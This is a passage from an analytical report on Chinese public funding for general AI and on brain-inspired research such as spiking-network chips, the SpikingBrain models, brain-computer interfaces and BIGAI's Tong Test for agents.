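The office's guide provides for up to 43 two-year projects but doesn't give their total funding. Up to 18 of them would build software agents for nine areas of science. The office wants the agents to reach at least 30,000 researchers and contribute to at least five scientific breakthroughs. "AGI" appears in the guide only once, in a requirement that a data storage system prove useful in "AGI4S". This presumably means "AGI for science", but the task is about moving data quickly between processors and disks.

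### The brain project

In September 2021 the science ministry announced 3.148 billion yuan ($437 million) for one call of the brain project, more than the four AI calls combined. Most of the topics in the brain project call were in neuroscience and medicine rather than brain-like AI.

The call had 59 topics, 15 of them reserved for young scientists. The other 44 break down as follows:

- 22 on how the brain works, from sleep and memory to language
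- 7 on brain diseases and disorders
- 10 on brain-like computing and brain-computer interfaces
- 3 on the development of children and teenagers
- 2 on research tools

Four of the ten computing topics were on brain-computer interfaces or brain stimulation, mainly for patients. The other six were on AI and covered two kinds of chip, spiking networks, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), unmanned systems and machine hearing.

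The ministry didn't say how much each field would get, but the AI share can be roughly estimated. It planned 86 young scientists' projects at up to 5 million yuan each, which could use 430 million. About 2.7 billion would remain for at least 53 full projects, since nine of the 44 topics had room for two. If they split this equally, each project would get about 51 million yuan, and the six AI topics would get about 300 million ($43 million) in total.

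They certainly did not all cost the same. Two of the medical topics together required researchers to recruit at least 26,000 people for dementia studies and follow them for at least four years, which probably costs much more than writing algorithms. But making experimental chips is expensive too. The 300 million is therefore only a guess at the scale, though AI was almost certainly a minor part of the call.

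One of the six topics contains the clearest reference to AGI in any of these calls. The ministry wanted reinforcement learning to "approach a more advanced artificial general intelligence" (人工通用智能). This phrase puts "general" immediately before "intelligence", which makes it closer to the English "AGI" than the usual Chinese term is. The ministry also wanted an open platform on which researchers could develop and test such systems.

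The required results were much more modest. The team had to produce at least three learning methods, beat the best published algorithms by 5 percent, and show that its system could transfer what it had learned to a new task using no more than 20 examples. It also had to build an environment where at least three agents interacted. A good team could meet all these requirements without coming close to AGI, and the ministry would have to count the project as a success.

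The NSFC now runs the brain project. Its March 2026 notice offered at least 32 topics, normally with one project each, and allowed work to continue until the end of 2030. Applicants may add money from local governments, companies and investors to the central grant. The notice does not give the total funding, and only registered users can see the list of topics, so outsiders can't tell whether funding for brain-like AI has grown since 2021.

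Other budgets also fund brain-like AI. A 2021 programme on combining biotechnology with information technology had 670 million yuan for 16 topics, according to *生物与信息融合（BT与IT融合）”重点专项2021年度项目申报指南*. Its aims included brain-like intelligence, DNA data storage and programming living cells. Only part of this money belongs in a total for brain-like AI, because a lot of it is for biology.

### Basic research grants from the NSFC

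The NSFC's programme on "explainable and generalizable" AI involves much less money, but its guide shows more clearly what each kind of work could receive. For 2025 the National Natural Science Foundation of China planned:

- about 15 exploratory projects at around 400,000 yuan each
- about 6 larger projects at around 3 million yuan each
- about 3 "integration projects" at 8 to 12 million yuan each

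That comes to 48 to 60 million yuan ($6.7 to $8.3 million) in direct costs over three or four years.

LLMs did better in this programme than the alternatives. One of the three integration topics was a general-purpose large model that keeps memory separate from reasoning. The funded team would have to train it from scratch, with at least 7 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of data, and help explain why next-token prediction works so well for training. If the NSFC funded all three integration topics equally, this one would get between a sixth and a fifth of the programme's money. Some of the small exploratory grants were also for research on large models.

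Brain-inspired AI and embodied AI each had one topic in the middle group, worth about 3 million yuan. In brain-inspired AI, the NSFC wanted artificial neurons that copy how real ones save energy and process signals in their branches. In embodied AI, it wanted a "humanlike" way for agents to learn by acting in complex physical surroundings. The group had nine topics but only about six grants, so either topic could have received nothing.

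The guide therefore supports part of CSET's argument, since the NSFC did consider several approaches. It gives less support to the idea that China is betting on alternatives to LLMs, because the largest relevant grant was for a better LLM. Tang and Yao both consider memory an unsolved problem for today's models, so the NSFC picked a question that LLM developers also think matters.

In a special call in late 2024, the NSFC was more critical of the way companies develop AI. It said that China lacked major original results in basic AI research, and told applicants to avoid "blindly" competing on computing power and resource consumption. Zhu makes a similar complaint about the American approach, but the NSFC still wanted new techniques for generative AI, which includes LLMs, as well as research on the mathematics of data and on safety. It also encouraged teams to test their work on Chinese hardware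 and software, so the shortage of foreign chips was probably one reason for its warning about computing power.

The NSFC has put more emphasis on AI for science since then. It had launched a joint initiative on the subject with the science ministry in March 2023, according to *Inside China's AI for Science Strategy* from IGCC, a University of California institute that studies international security. The "explainable and generalizable" programme's 2026 topics include generative models that obey physical constraints and neural networks with built-in geometric symmetries, according to NYU Shanghai's *2026 NSFC Major Research Plan* (2026).

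A separate 2026 call covers AI in fields such as fusion energy and biomanufacturing. The University of Marburg's *China’s AI Priorities Reflected in Latest Science Funding Call* (2026) summarises Arcesati's analysis of the call for MERICS. The individual grants are relatively modest, but Arcesati sees them as part of a systematic, long-term effort. She says Chinese policymakers hope AI for science will change how research works and might also help lead to AGI. The grants themselves pay for scientific tools that would be useful even without AGI.

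CGTN's *China boosts 2026 science funding, focusing on basic research* (2026) reports a significant increase in the NSFC's budget. But the NSFC supports every branch of science, so funding for general AI may not increase.

### General AI beside the metaverse

In 2023 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) invited companies and institutes to take on tasks in four "future industries": the metaverse, humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and general AI (MIIT, *关于组织开展2023年未来产业创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知*, 2023). Each province could recommend up to 15 projects in each industry, and up to five organisations could apply together.

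The ministry treated all four headings as young industries that needed better products and more customers. Two of the three besides general AI are also on CSET's list of possible routes to general AI, but the ministry did not present them that way. Its tasks under general AI included a large model for cybersecurity that could handle at least 30 kinds of job, and systems to help officials write documents or doctors question patients. The ministry was clearly using "general AI" to mean large models with many uses.

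MIIT dropped the general AI heading from its 2025 list. *关于开展2025年人工智能产业及赋能新型工业化创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2025) concentrates on the foundations of the AI industry, AI in manufacturing, smart products and shared technical support. This is good evidence for the adoption-first reading, at least for this ministry, because it had already used the label "general AI" before choosing to organise its work around factories.

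The lists are harder to use as evidence of spending because they set tasks, quotas and deadlines, and a place on one is mainly official recognition. That recognition can help a company attract money from local governments, banks and investors. For example, in *关于组织推荐2023年工业和信息化部未来产业创新任务揭榜挂帅申报工作的通知* (2023), the Chongqing Municipal Commission of Economy and Information Technology told the city's districts to publicise the competition. The commission then chose which applicants to recommend to Beijing.

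The central government also encouraged local spending that doesn't appear in its own budget. In 2025 the ministry let most provinces recommend up to 50 projects, but gave 20 extra places to Beijing, Shanghai, Shandong, Hunan, Guangdong and Sichuan because they had promised supporting measures.

### State banks, funds and local subsidies

The largest sums come from institutions that expect repayment or a return. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China promised at least 1 trillion yuan in financial support for the AI industry over five years. That month the state also set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan to buy shares in companies.

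Local governments have long run similar funds. In a government guidance fund, officials put in some public money and invite state companies, banks and private investors to add more. The fund then buys stakes in companies the government wants to support. For example, the state-led funds that backed Zhipu came to own part of the company and could profit when it listed in Hong Kong.

The announced size of such funds can be misleading. CSET researchers Luong, Arnold and Murphy found in 2021 that guidance funds across all industries had aimed to raise about 11 trillion yuan in total but had raised less than half of that by early 2020. Not all of the money raised was public, and much of it may still have been uninvested while the funds looked for suitable companies.

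Local subsidies are usually smaller, but companies don't have to pay them back. Many cities issue vouchers that cover part of the cost of renting computing power. In July 2025 Shanghai announced vouchers worth 1 billion yuan, with 600 million for computing and the rest for using models and buying data. Both a team working on AGI and a company building a customer service chatbot could use a computing voucher, so the total doesn't show how much went to either.

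### One trillion yuan and Stargate

The Bank of China has promised 1 trillion yuan over five years, which is 200 billion yuan (about $28 billion) a year if spread evenly. People often compare this with $100 billion a year for Stargate, the American data centre venture led by OpenAI and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Stargate announced plans in January 2025 to invest $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately, so an even split would be $125 billion a year. On these figures, the United States appears to be spending about four times as much.

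The main problem is that a loan costs the lender much less than its face value. Suppose the Bank of China lent 200 billion yuan at the start of each year, charged 1 percentage point less than the normal rate of interest, and got nothing back until the five years were over. It would give up 2 billion yuan in interest in the first year, 4 billion in the second, and so on up to 10 billion in the fifth:

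2 + 4 + 6 + 8 + 10 = 30 billion yuan

The subsidy would then be 3 percent of the trillion yuan, or about $830 million a year instead of $28 billion. The 1-point discount is only an assumption, and if 5 percent of the lending were never repaid, the cost would rise by 50 billion yuan. If the bank charged the normal rate and everyone repaid, there might be no subsidy, though companies could still benefit from loans that other banks would have refused.

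With an equity investment, the state can lose everything it puts in or make a profit. A research grant costs the state its full amount, because the scientists don't have to repay it whatever the result. This is why 2.4 billion yuan in grants can matter more to basic research than its size suggests, because few banks would lend to a team with an untested theory of learning.

The two sums also pay for different things. Stargate is a private venture to build data centres, mostly for one company that wants to build AGI. The Bank of China offered its support to the whole AI industry, which could include a chip factory, a robot manufacturer or a steelworks buying inspection software. The Chinese sum comes from a single bank, so it excludes support from other state banks and what Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance spend themselves. A fair comparison would set Stargate against Chinese companies' spending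 on data centres, and Chinese research grants against American ones.

### Why there is no reliable total

Published estimates of Chinese public spending on AI differ enormously, largely because they measure different things.

In 2019, CSET researchers Acharya and Arnold estimated that China's public spending on AI research and development in 2018 was between about $2 billion and $8.4 billion, including defence, for which they had much less evidence. They started from the budgets of the main public programmes and estimated how much of each went to AI. This method comes closest to measuring what matters here, but the result depends heavily on what counts as AI, and the figure is now eight years old.

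The economists Beraja, Peng, Yang and Yuchtman instead looked at investments and found that government-backed venture funds had put about $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023, or roughly $8 billion a year on average. They traced individual deals rather than relying on announced targets. But the money bought shares, and a company classified as "AI" may spend it on salespeople as well as research.

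Bank of America analysts used the broadest measure, capital spending, which includes data centres, chips and power supplies. In 2025 they expected that year's total to reach 600 to 700 billion yuan, with about 400 billion ($56 billion) coming from the government. Of the three measures, this is the most useful for judging how much computing power China is adding, but it doesn't separate out spending on AGI, because the same data centre can run both a bank's chatbot and an AGI experiment.

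Adding the three together could count the same money twice. If a state fund invests in a company that uses the money to build a data centre, the same yuan would appear under both investment and capital spending. Under the matching rules, a local grant could also count both in the city's budget and as part of a national project.

None of these estimates has a separate figure for general AI. The funding calls that name it, or something close to it, total around 140 to 150 million yuan (about $20 million), which is only a very low minimum, and even this includes work on chips, materials and medicine. The young scientists' projects of 2022 had 40 million yuan, the brain project's topic on reinforcement learning had perhaps 50 million, and the NSFC's 2025 programme had 48 to 60 million.

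The true figure is certainly higher. Military research is largely secret, and the megaproject office called its 2026 tasks the first batch of "open" projects, which suggests it may assign others without a public competition. The calls also leave out the regular budgets of state-backed institutes. That is probably the most important gap for general AI, because an institute such as BIGAI can pay its scientists and run its laboratories for years without winning any of these grants.

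## Brain-like intelligence: the programme and its results

China's largest programme for brain-like AI, the China Brain Project, is mainly a neuroscience programme. Its planners call the design "one body, two wings" (一体两翼). The body is research on how the brain produces cognition. One wing is diagnosing and treating brain disease, and the other is brain-like technology, including AI, chips and brain-computer interfaces.

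The government approved the project in 2016, but work began only in 2021, according to *A call for international research on COVID-19-induced brain dysfunctions*. AI probably got a minor part of that year's money. The review *Computational neuroscience* gives mathematical models of the brain an important role in the "body" of the project, but describes China as a gap on the world map of that field. This was a handicap because such models are the natural link between studying neurons and designing algorithms.

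### Why the planners expected AI to gain

The brain handles many kinds of task, learns from a few examples and picks up new skills without erasing old ones, all on very little power. Artificial networks did these things badly when the project began. If scientists could find the circuits and learning rules responsible, engineers might be able to copy them. AI would also help brain research, as Hannas and colleagues explained in 2020, because brain mappers need it to label hundreds of millions of microscope images.

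The weak point is the step from basic brain research to brain-inspired AI. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but Hannas and colleagues point out that wiring limits what a brain can compute without determining it. The maps will also take a long time. In September 2025 the Chinese Academy of Sciences and two partners set up an international consortium to map the brains of marmosets, macaques and humans. Mu-ming Poo chairs it, and its roadmap covers 25 years, according to *From the brain cell atlas to precision neurology*. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which calls for a brain-inspired general intelligence system, ends in 2030.

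Without waiting for the brain maps, Chinese engineers have borrowed a few features of neurons that biologists have known about for decades, above all the spike.

### How a spiking network computes

In an ordinary network, each unit multiplies its inputs by the strengths of its connections (the weights), adds up the results and passes on a number such as 0.37. A spiking unit passes on either a spike or nothing, and it remembers some of what it has received. The usual version is the "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, which behaves like a leaking bucket that tips over when it is full. At each time step:

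1. The unit keeps a fixed fraction of its charge from the previous step. The rest leaks away.
2. It adds the input that has just arrived.
3. If the charge has reached a threshold, the unit sends a spike and its charge goes back to zero.
4. If not, it sends nothing and carries the charge forward.

Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SpikingBrain*, write the rule in a form that simplifies, when there has been no spike, to

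v(t+1) = λ · v(t) + x(t+1)

Here v is the charge, x is the input and λ is the fraction that survives the leak. Suppose that λ is 0.9, the threshold is 1 and the unit receives an input of 0.4 at every step:

| Step | Charge kept | New input | Total charge | Spike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | no |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.4 | 0.76 | no |
| 3 | 0.684 | 0.4 | 1.084 | yes |
| 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | no |

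The unit will spike at every third step for as long as the input lasts. With an input of 0.6, it would spike at every second step. With an input of 0.09, it would never spike, because the charge would level off at 0.9, where the leak cancels out the input. The unit therefore turns the strength of a signal into the number and timing of its spikes, and doesn't spike for weak signals.

Now suppose the unit connects to a second unit with a weight of 0.5. The second unit receives 0.5 at step 3 and nothing at the other steps. A suitable chip does one addition at step 3 and stays idle the rest of the time, whereas an ordinary network would multiply and add at every step. The chip saves energy by staying idle, which a graphics chip (GPU) can't do in the same way because it runs to a fixed clock.

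Even a spiking network greatly simplifies the brain. Hannas and colleagues note that the integrate-and-fire model leaves out chemicals that act between neurons and rhythms that spread across the whole brain. They also quote an estimate that only 5 to 10 percent of a real neuron's input comes from the previous layer, compared with nearly all of it in an artificial network.

### Why spiking networks are hard to train

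Backpropagation depends on calculating how a small change in each weight would change the error. In a spiking network, a small change usually has no effect, since a charge of 0.76 and a charge of 0.77 both produce no spike. At the threshold, the output jumps from 0 to 1. The slope that backpropagation uses to adjust the weights is therefore zero nearly everywhere and undefined at the threshold.

The common remedy is to treat the jump as a smooth curve during training, a method called the "surrogate gradient". Zeng and colleagues write that this approximation can attribute a result to the wrong units, and that the reset after each spike stops the error signal from reaching earlier time steps.

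Another option is to train an ordinary network and convert it to a spiking one. This avoids the missing slope but tends to lose accuracy. A unit can send at most one spike per step, so it can't represent a value above 1, and an uneven flow of input can trigger spikes that should not occur.

The problem is worse for larger models. Developers can train large models quickly because GPUs do huge numbers of calculations at once, but here the charge at each step depends on the charge at the step before, so a computer has to work through the steps in order.

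### Tianjic and the Darwin machines

Researchers at Tsinghua University presented Tianjic, probably the best-known Chinese brain-like chip, in *Nature* in 2019. It can run spiking and ordinary neural networks side by side, which the researchers described as a step towards AGI. In their main demonstration, one chip controlled a riderless bicycle that kept its balance, followed a person, avoided obstacles and obeyed spoken commands. They compared the chip's speed and energy use with a GPU's. But Tianjic has only about 40,000 artificial neurons, so the comparison has little relevance to LLMs, which have billions of parameters.

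Zhejiang University has built much larger systems. *Darwin3* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2023) describes a chip with 575 processing cores, each of which can simulate up to 4,096 neurons, for a total of about 2.35 million. A core looks up a connection only when a spike arrives. Users can program different kinds of neurons and learning rules, and the chip can adjust its weights while it runs.

Darwin3 uses 5.47 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each time a spike crosses a connection. The figures for two well-known American chips, Intel's Loihi and IBM's TrueNorth, are 23.6 and 26, though a much smaller chip called ANP-I needs only 1.5. Ma and colleagues also tested Darwin3 on standard recognition tasks, mostly with ordinary networks that they had trained and then converted:

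- **Handwritten digits.** Darwin3 and Loihi both got 99.79 percent right. Darwin3 was slightly slower, at 6.48 milliseconds against 6.13.
- **Hand gestures.** Darwin3 scored 89.60 percent, Loihi 89.64 and ANP-I 92.
- **Small photographs in ten categories.** Darwin3 scored 90.17 percent and TrueNorth 83.41.

Ma and colleagues say these results put Darwin3 in the lead on accuracy and speed. This overstates the results, since only the last is a clear win on accuracy. They compared Darwin3 with other brain-like chips, not with LLMs. Ordinary neural networks could already classify such photographs more accurately about a decade ago.

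In August 2025 the university combined 960 of these chips into a computer called Darwin Monkey, or Wukong. Zhejiang University's *World's first 2-billion-neuron brain-inspired computer unveiled by ZJU* (2025) presents it as the first machine with dedicated brain-like chips to pass two billion neurons. It has more than 100 billion synapses (connections) and uses about 2,000 watts, roughly as much as an electric kettle. Intel's Hala Point, the previous record holder, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, according to Live Science's *China's 'Darwin Monkey' is the world's largest brain-inspired supercomputer*. Hala Point may therefore still be the larger machine by number of synapses.

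The name refers to the macaque, whose brain the machine is supposed to match roughly in scale. But the machine's two billion neurons share 100 billion synapses, or only about 50 per neuron, while a human neuron can have up to 50,000. insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil ‘Brain-Like’ Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025), citing Chinese state media, reported that the developers also said the machine combined "advanced thinking abilities" with vision, hearing, language and learning, but the number of neurons is not evidence of that. A fair comparison with an LLM would need both systems' scores on the same tests and the energy each used to get them.

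Live Science reports that Darwin Monkey's developers hope it will help neuroscientists run simulations and be a step toward AGI. The first goal is more plausible, because a brain simulator needs many artificial neurons that behave somewhat like real ones, and the machine has them.

### BrainCog

Zeng Yi's BrainCog platform gives researchers ready-made neurons, learning rules and models of 28 brain areas to combine into larger systems. Zeng and colleagues have used it to play the video game Flappy Bird, help drones make decisions, compose music and have a humanoid robot play the piano. These are separate models built from shared parts, rather than a single system that can do all of these tasks.

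One of BrainCog's training methods corrects some faults of surrogate gradients. It reached 99.58 percent accuracy on handwritten digits and 92.33 percent on small photographs, compared with 99.42 and 89.49 percent for an earlier method. Zeng and colleagues estimate that it uses about one thirty-fifth as much energy as an ordinary network on the digits and one twenty-seventh as much on the photographs.

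These energy figures look calculated rather than measured. Multiplying the claimed saving by the share of units that fire gives about 2.9 for both methods on every dataset. The saving therefore seems to come from a formula in which half as many spikes means half as much energy. That is a reasonable first estimate, but it assumes that spikes account for all of the chip's energy use.

Another result is more relevant to general AI. Zeng and colleagues used a learning rule based on the timing of spikes to train a network to recognise digits, without giving it the right answers. With ten training images, it got 51.45 percent right, compared with 47.12 percent for a similar ordinary network. With 200 images, the lead shrank to less than two points. This partly supports the idea that brain-like learning needs less data, but the advantage is small and the task is very easy. Today's LLMs can often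 learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt, though only after training on enormous amounts of text.

### SpikingBrain

The Chinese Academy of Sciences has gone furthest in building language models with spiking neurons. Xu Bo, one of the two scientists leading the SpikingBrain project, had earlier proposed with Poo using ideas from the brain to make LLMs cheaper. The academy and the NSFC help fund the project.

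Pan and colleagues built their 2025 models by making three changes to Qwen2.5-7B, an open, pretrained LLM from Alibaba with about 7 billion parameters.

In a standard LLM, attention compares each token with every earlier token, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation attention needs. In SpikingBrain-7B, some layers compare each token with only about the previous 4,000, and the others keep a running summary of fixed size. The computation therefore grows only in proportion to the length.

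A second model, SpikingBrain-76B, is a mixture-of-experts model built by copying parts of Qwen. It has 76 billion parameters but uses about 12 billion at a time.

The model turns each internal value into a whole-number spike count by dividing it by a threshold and rounding. For example, a value of 2.6 and a threshold of 0.5 give 5.2, which rounds to 5. In binary, 5 is 101, so the unit sends a spike in the time slots worth 4 and 1 and stays silent in the slot worth 2. The next unit can then compute five times the weight by shifting and adding, without multiplying. The threshold rises and falls with the average size of the values, which prevents units from firing constantly or falling silent.

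This neuron no longer leaks, and it has no time steps during training. That solves the training problem, but the remaining method rounds numbers, as many LLM developers do anyway, and writes them as pulses. When SpikingBrain runs on a GPU, it is essentially an LLM with rounded numbers and attention that needs less compute.

The SpikingBrain models kept most of Qwen's ability after training on about 150 billion more tokens, roughly 2 percent of what training a new model usually takes. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, SpikingBrain-7B scored 65.84, compared with 74.21 for Qwen2.5-7B. SpikingBrain-76B came closer but still scored slightly lower on all five tests than the much smaller model it came from. These scores are for versions without spikes. Adding spikes and rounding the weights lowered scores by another one to two points on average.

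The best-known claim about SpikingBrain-7B is that it starts to answer more than 100 times faster than Qwen2.5 when the input is 4 million tokens long. Pan and colleagues extrapolated that figure because they could not easily run Qwen2.5 on so much text. At 1 million tokens, they measured a 26.5-fold speed-up. Both figures are for ordinary Nvidia GPUs, and the gain comes from attention that needs less computation, not from the spikes.

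The claimed energy saving does depend on spikes. Pan and colleagues used published energy figures of 1.5 picojoules for an ordinary 16-bit multiplication and addition, 0.23 for an 8-bit one and 0.03 for an 8-bit addition alone. Their model sends an average of 1.13 spikes per value, so they estimate that it uses 1.13 × 0.03, or about 0.034, picojoules for the equivalent operation. The 16-bit operation would use more than 40 times as much energy, and the 8-bit one nearly seven times as much.

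Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes idealised hardware. Darwin3, a real chip, uses about 180 times as much energy for each spike that crosses a connection as they allow for an addition. Most of the extra energy probably goes on fetching weights and moving spikes. Ordinary chips have similar overheads, so the saving could still be large, but the energy used for an addition isn't enough to estimate it.

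Chinese officials may care as much about the hardware as about the models' use of spikes. Pan and colleagues trained both models on hundreds of GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX, and one run lasted more than two weeks without interruption. The chips achieved 23.4 percent of their theoretical speed, compared with 25.8 percent for a cluster of Nvidia A800s. This result is unrelated to the brain, but it is useful evidence that Chinese laboratories can train mid-sized models without Nvidia chips.

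### The 2026 version

In *SpikingBrain2.0*, Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with a newer Alibaba model, Qwen3-4B. They trained the converted model to reproduce the original's outputs. The conversion, including a version that handles images, took fewer than 7,000 hours of GPU time. That is very little computing, though this excludes what Alibaba used to train the original.

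The new model averaged 66.31 on eight general tests, compared with 69.58 for Qwen3-4B, and outscored it on one. The gap was much wider on hard mathematics. After extra training, the reasoning version solved 46.67 percent of the 2024 AIME problems, from a competition for American school students, while Qwen's reasoning version solved 76.67 percent. Both are small models, far behind today's leading LLMs.

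With an input of 4 million tokens, SpikingBrain2.0 began answering about ten times faster than Qwen3-4B, and this time Pan and colleagues measured both models. On eight GPUs, it also handled inputs of 10 million tokens, while Qwen ran out of memory at 4 million. But at 128,000 tokens, SpikingBrain2.0 took over 40 percent longer than Qwen to write each new token, although it began sooner. On RULER, which tests whether a model can find and use information in long texts, it scored 50.87, below Qwen's 62.28.

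Pan and colleagues also went beyond the idealised energy estimate of 2025 by designing a spiking circuit and an ordinary 8-bit circuit and simulating both with real data from the model. The spiking circuit took up 70.6 percent less area and used 46.5 percent less power at the higher of two clock speeds. The 2025 estimate had implied an energy saving of 85 percent over ordinary 8-bit arithmetic.

Even this result does not show that the spiking circuit uses less energy, because power is energy per second. The circuit processes the bits of each number one after another. If that makes a calculation take several times as long, the circuit could use more energy per calculation despite drawing less power. The published comparison covers power and area, but not energy per calculation.

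For practical use, Pan and colleagues made a separate version for Nvidia GPUs that uses ordinary 8-bit numbers instead of spikes. They explain that brain-like chips are "not yet widely available".

### Merging brains and machines

Hannas and Chang call the attempt to raise intelligence through brain-computer interfaces "merging". In *Bibliometric Analysis of China's Non-Therapeutic Brain-Computer Interface Research* (2024), they and colleagues from CSET and King's College London looked for work that might improve healthy people's thinking.

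The researchers began with 1,562 papers from 2020 to 2022 that mentioned brain-computer interfaces and had at least one author in China. Two experts independently judged whether each paper showed "current or potential use" for enhancing cognition beyond restoring lost abilities. They agreed on 106. The researchers added 35 papers they had found separately and searched for more through co-authors and references. After several rounds of checking, they had 663 papers. A similar search of patents produced 346 records, of which they kept 114.

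Tianjin University led with 95 papers, followed by Shanghai Jiao Tong University with 55 and Tsinghua with 52. Much of the work was on processing brain signals, developing new materials and detecting mental or emotional states. Hannas and colleagues rated the work about as sophisticated as American and British research, and concluded that China was in a position to merge human and machine intelligence.

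The counts can't support that conclusion by themselves. "Potential use" is a broad test, because a better electrode for a paralysed patient might also help a healthy person one day. The search through co-authors naturally found more people in the same circles as the first batch. As in CSET's study of cognitive AI, the researchers didn't run a matching search for another country. They deliberately left out military uses, so the results do little to explain Qiyuan Lab's interest in these interfaces.

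The individual projects are impressive but still far from merging brains with machines. Fudan University tested a wireless device on the skulls of mice. Nankai University developed a way to reach the brain through the jugular vein without opening the skull. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation built a robot that implants flexible electrodes in animals' brains.

Tianjin University's work shows how little information brain-computer interfaces still carry. One common type shows a person a grid of squares on a screen and uses signals from the scalp to work out which square they have chosen. Tianjin's grid had about 100 squares in 2019 and more than 200 in 2023. This is good engineering, but doubling the number of squares adds only one bit of information to each choice. The larger grid makes a better keyboard, but mainly for people who can't type with their hands.

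Implants pick up clearer signals, but they risk infection, bleeding and scarring. In 2020 Hannas and colleagues also quoted the more basic objection that scientists don't understand the brain well enough to know which neurons to record from, a problem that faster electronics won't solve.

### More general, cheaper or neither?

None of these projects has yet produced AI that is more general than ordinary LLMs. The SpikingBrain models are the most versatile systems, but their versatility comes from Qwen. BrainCog comes closer to a different approach to general AI, but its published successes are on small tasks.

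The case for more efficient computing is stronger. SpikingBrain processes long inputs much faster, on hardware already on sale. But developers with no interest in the brain use similar shortcuts. One of the two main attention methods in SpikingBrain2.0, for example, comes from the Chinese LLM company Moonshot AI. Pan and colleagues point out that linear attention resembles human memory because it keeps a compressed, constantly updated summary. The resemblance is loose, and engineers could have arrived at the same method just by looking for ways to use less computer memory.

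Spikes themselves have shown savings on small tasks with special chips. For language models, the evidence is still an estimate and a simulation.

Defenders of the approach reply that it shouldn't be judged on GPUs, because they can't stay idle between spikes. Pan and colleagues argue that circuits that can do so could make large models practical in phones and factories, and that their own models give chip designers a target. This is a fair point, since GPUs became good at training neural networks partly because researchers had useful networks to run on them, and brain-like chips haven't had that advantage.

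The reply holds for energy but not for generality, because a perfect spiking chip would let SpikingBrain use less energy without changing its answers. A stronger argument for general AI would be that brain-like chips can learn while they work, which Tang Jie and others consider one of the main abilities today's LLMs lack. Darwin3 can do this, but the published demonstration is a small network that learned to recognise handwritten digits with 96 percent accuracy.

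The energy question would be fairly easy to settle. Researchers could run SpikingBrain on a brain-like chip and the original Qwen model on a GPU with ordinary 8-bit numbers, give both the same questions, and measure how much electricity each used and how many questions it answered correctly. The claim about generality needs a harder test, in which a spiking system learns a series of unfamiliar tasks over several months, remembers the earlier ones, and does better than an LLM trained on the same amount of data.

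## Embodied general AI in Beijing and Wuhan

BIGAI, which Song-Chun Zhu directs in Beijing, is the clearest example of a Chinese state-backed institute whose stated aim is general AI. Its researchers want to build an agent that decides for itself what to do, and they train and test such agents in simulated homes. Zhu is also chief scientist of an institute in Wuhan that aims to simulate a whole city.

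### The institute and its backers

Zhu moved back to China in 2020 after 28 years in the United States, where the Pentagon helped fund his research, according to The Guardian. BIGAI opened the same year. In its July 2026 brochure, the institute describes itself as a non-profit research body guided by Beijing's Party committee and city government and supported by the national science and education ministries. BIGAI itself translates the name of its subject as "Artificial General Intelligence" and includes the letters A, G and I in its logo, so the translation is not in doubt here.

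In 2023 BIGAI and Peking University set up a national key laboratory for general AI with the science ministry's approval, and the education ministry backs a joint doctoral programme. BIGAI has also received money from the national AI megaproject, since two of the papers discussed below credit the same megaproject grant. The papers don't give the amount, but the grant shows that the megaproject has paid for work explicitly about AGI.

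BIGAI calls its way of organising research a "new whole-nation system". University professors explore ideas, BIGAI combines the results into one system, and joint laboratories with companies put them to use. BIGAI's technical slogan is Zhu's "small data, big tasks".

The institute also advertises applications in more than 20 industries, including software that detects leaks by sound in six aluminium plants and a tool that helps teachers prepare lessons in over 100 schools. Several companies in the brochure are raising money from investors. Continued state funding for BIGAI would therefore be weak evidence that officials want general AI for its own sake, because they could be funding it for the products alone.

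### An agent that chooses its own tasks

Zhu's team set out the design most clearly in an article on how to test AGI. Peng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *The Tong Test*, define a task as a pair:

T = (φ_initial, φ_target)

φ_initial covers all the situations that count as a starting point, and φ_target covers all those that count as success. If the task is to fill a cup, φ_initial includes every room with an empty cup in it, and φ_target includes every room where that cup is full. Peng and colleagues use sets of situations because no two rooms are exactly alike.

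Zhu's agent is supposed to set its own goals, whereas most robots get theirs from a person. It is meant to do this using two systems. The V system holds the agent's values, which rate some situations above others. The U system holds what the agent knows about physical and social rules. Peng and colleagues give the example of a hungry monkey. Hunger makes having a banana valuable, so getting one becomes the task. The monkey can't jump two metres, so it climbs the tree.

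They distinguish these values from the rewards in ordinary reinforcement learning, which help an agent reach a particular goal. A preference for tidiness, for example, applies in every room and needn't change with the task. The difference is real but not absolute, since a developer could also write a reward for tidiness that applied everywhere.

Designers can write the values into the agent, for example by giving human safety a high value, or the agent can learn them from people's preferences and corrections, which is close to what LLM developers already do. Peng and colleagues also want a separate system to restrain the agent, so they evidently don't expect good values to be enough.

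Their five levels of value run from survival needs through emotional and social values to the good of the group. They draw on Western psychology, including Maslow's hierarchy of needs, and say the agent should follow the values of human society rather than those of any organisation.

### The Tong Test

The Tong Test, named after the first syllable of the Chinese word for "general", grades an agent on its values and five abilities: vision, language, reasoning, movement and learning. Each has five levels, so the result is six numbers. Cleaning a table might require level 2 in vision and values, and level 3 in movement and reasoning. An agent's grade for each ability is the highest level of task it can complete.

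To test an agent's values, the examiners put it in a scene without telling it what to do. In one example, a cup stands close to the edge of a table. If the agent moves the cup to a safer place, Peng and colleagues take this as a sign that it values safety.

This is a clever way to test initiative, which most AI tests don't measure because they begin with an instruction. But one action doesn't show which value motivated it. An agent that values tidiness might move the same cup, and so might a program with a rule about cups. Examiners would need many scenes in which safety and tidiness call for different actions.

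Peng and colleagues proposed the Tong test but did not score any agent on it. Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI* quotes Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher, who considers such tests useful but not "definitive measurement devices", because general intelligence is less precisely defined than temperature.

### What TongTong can do

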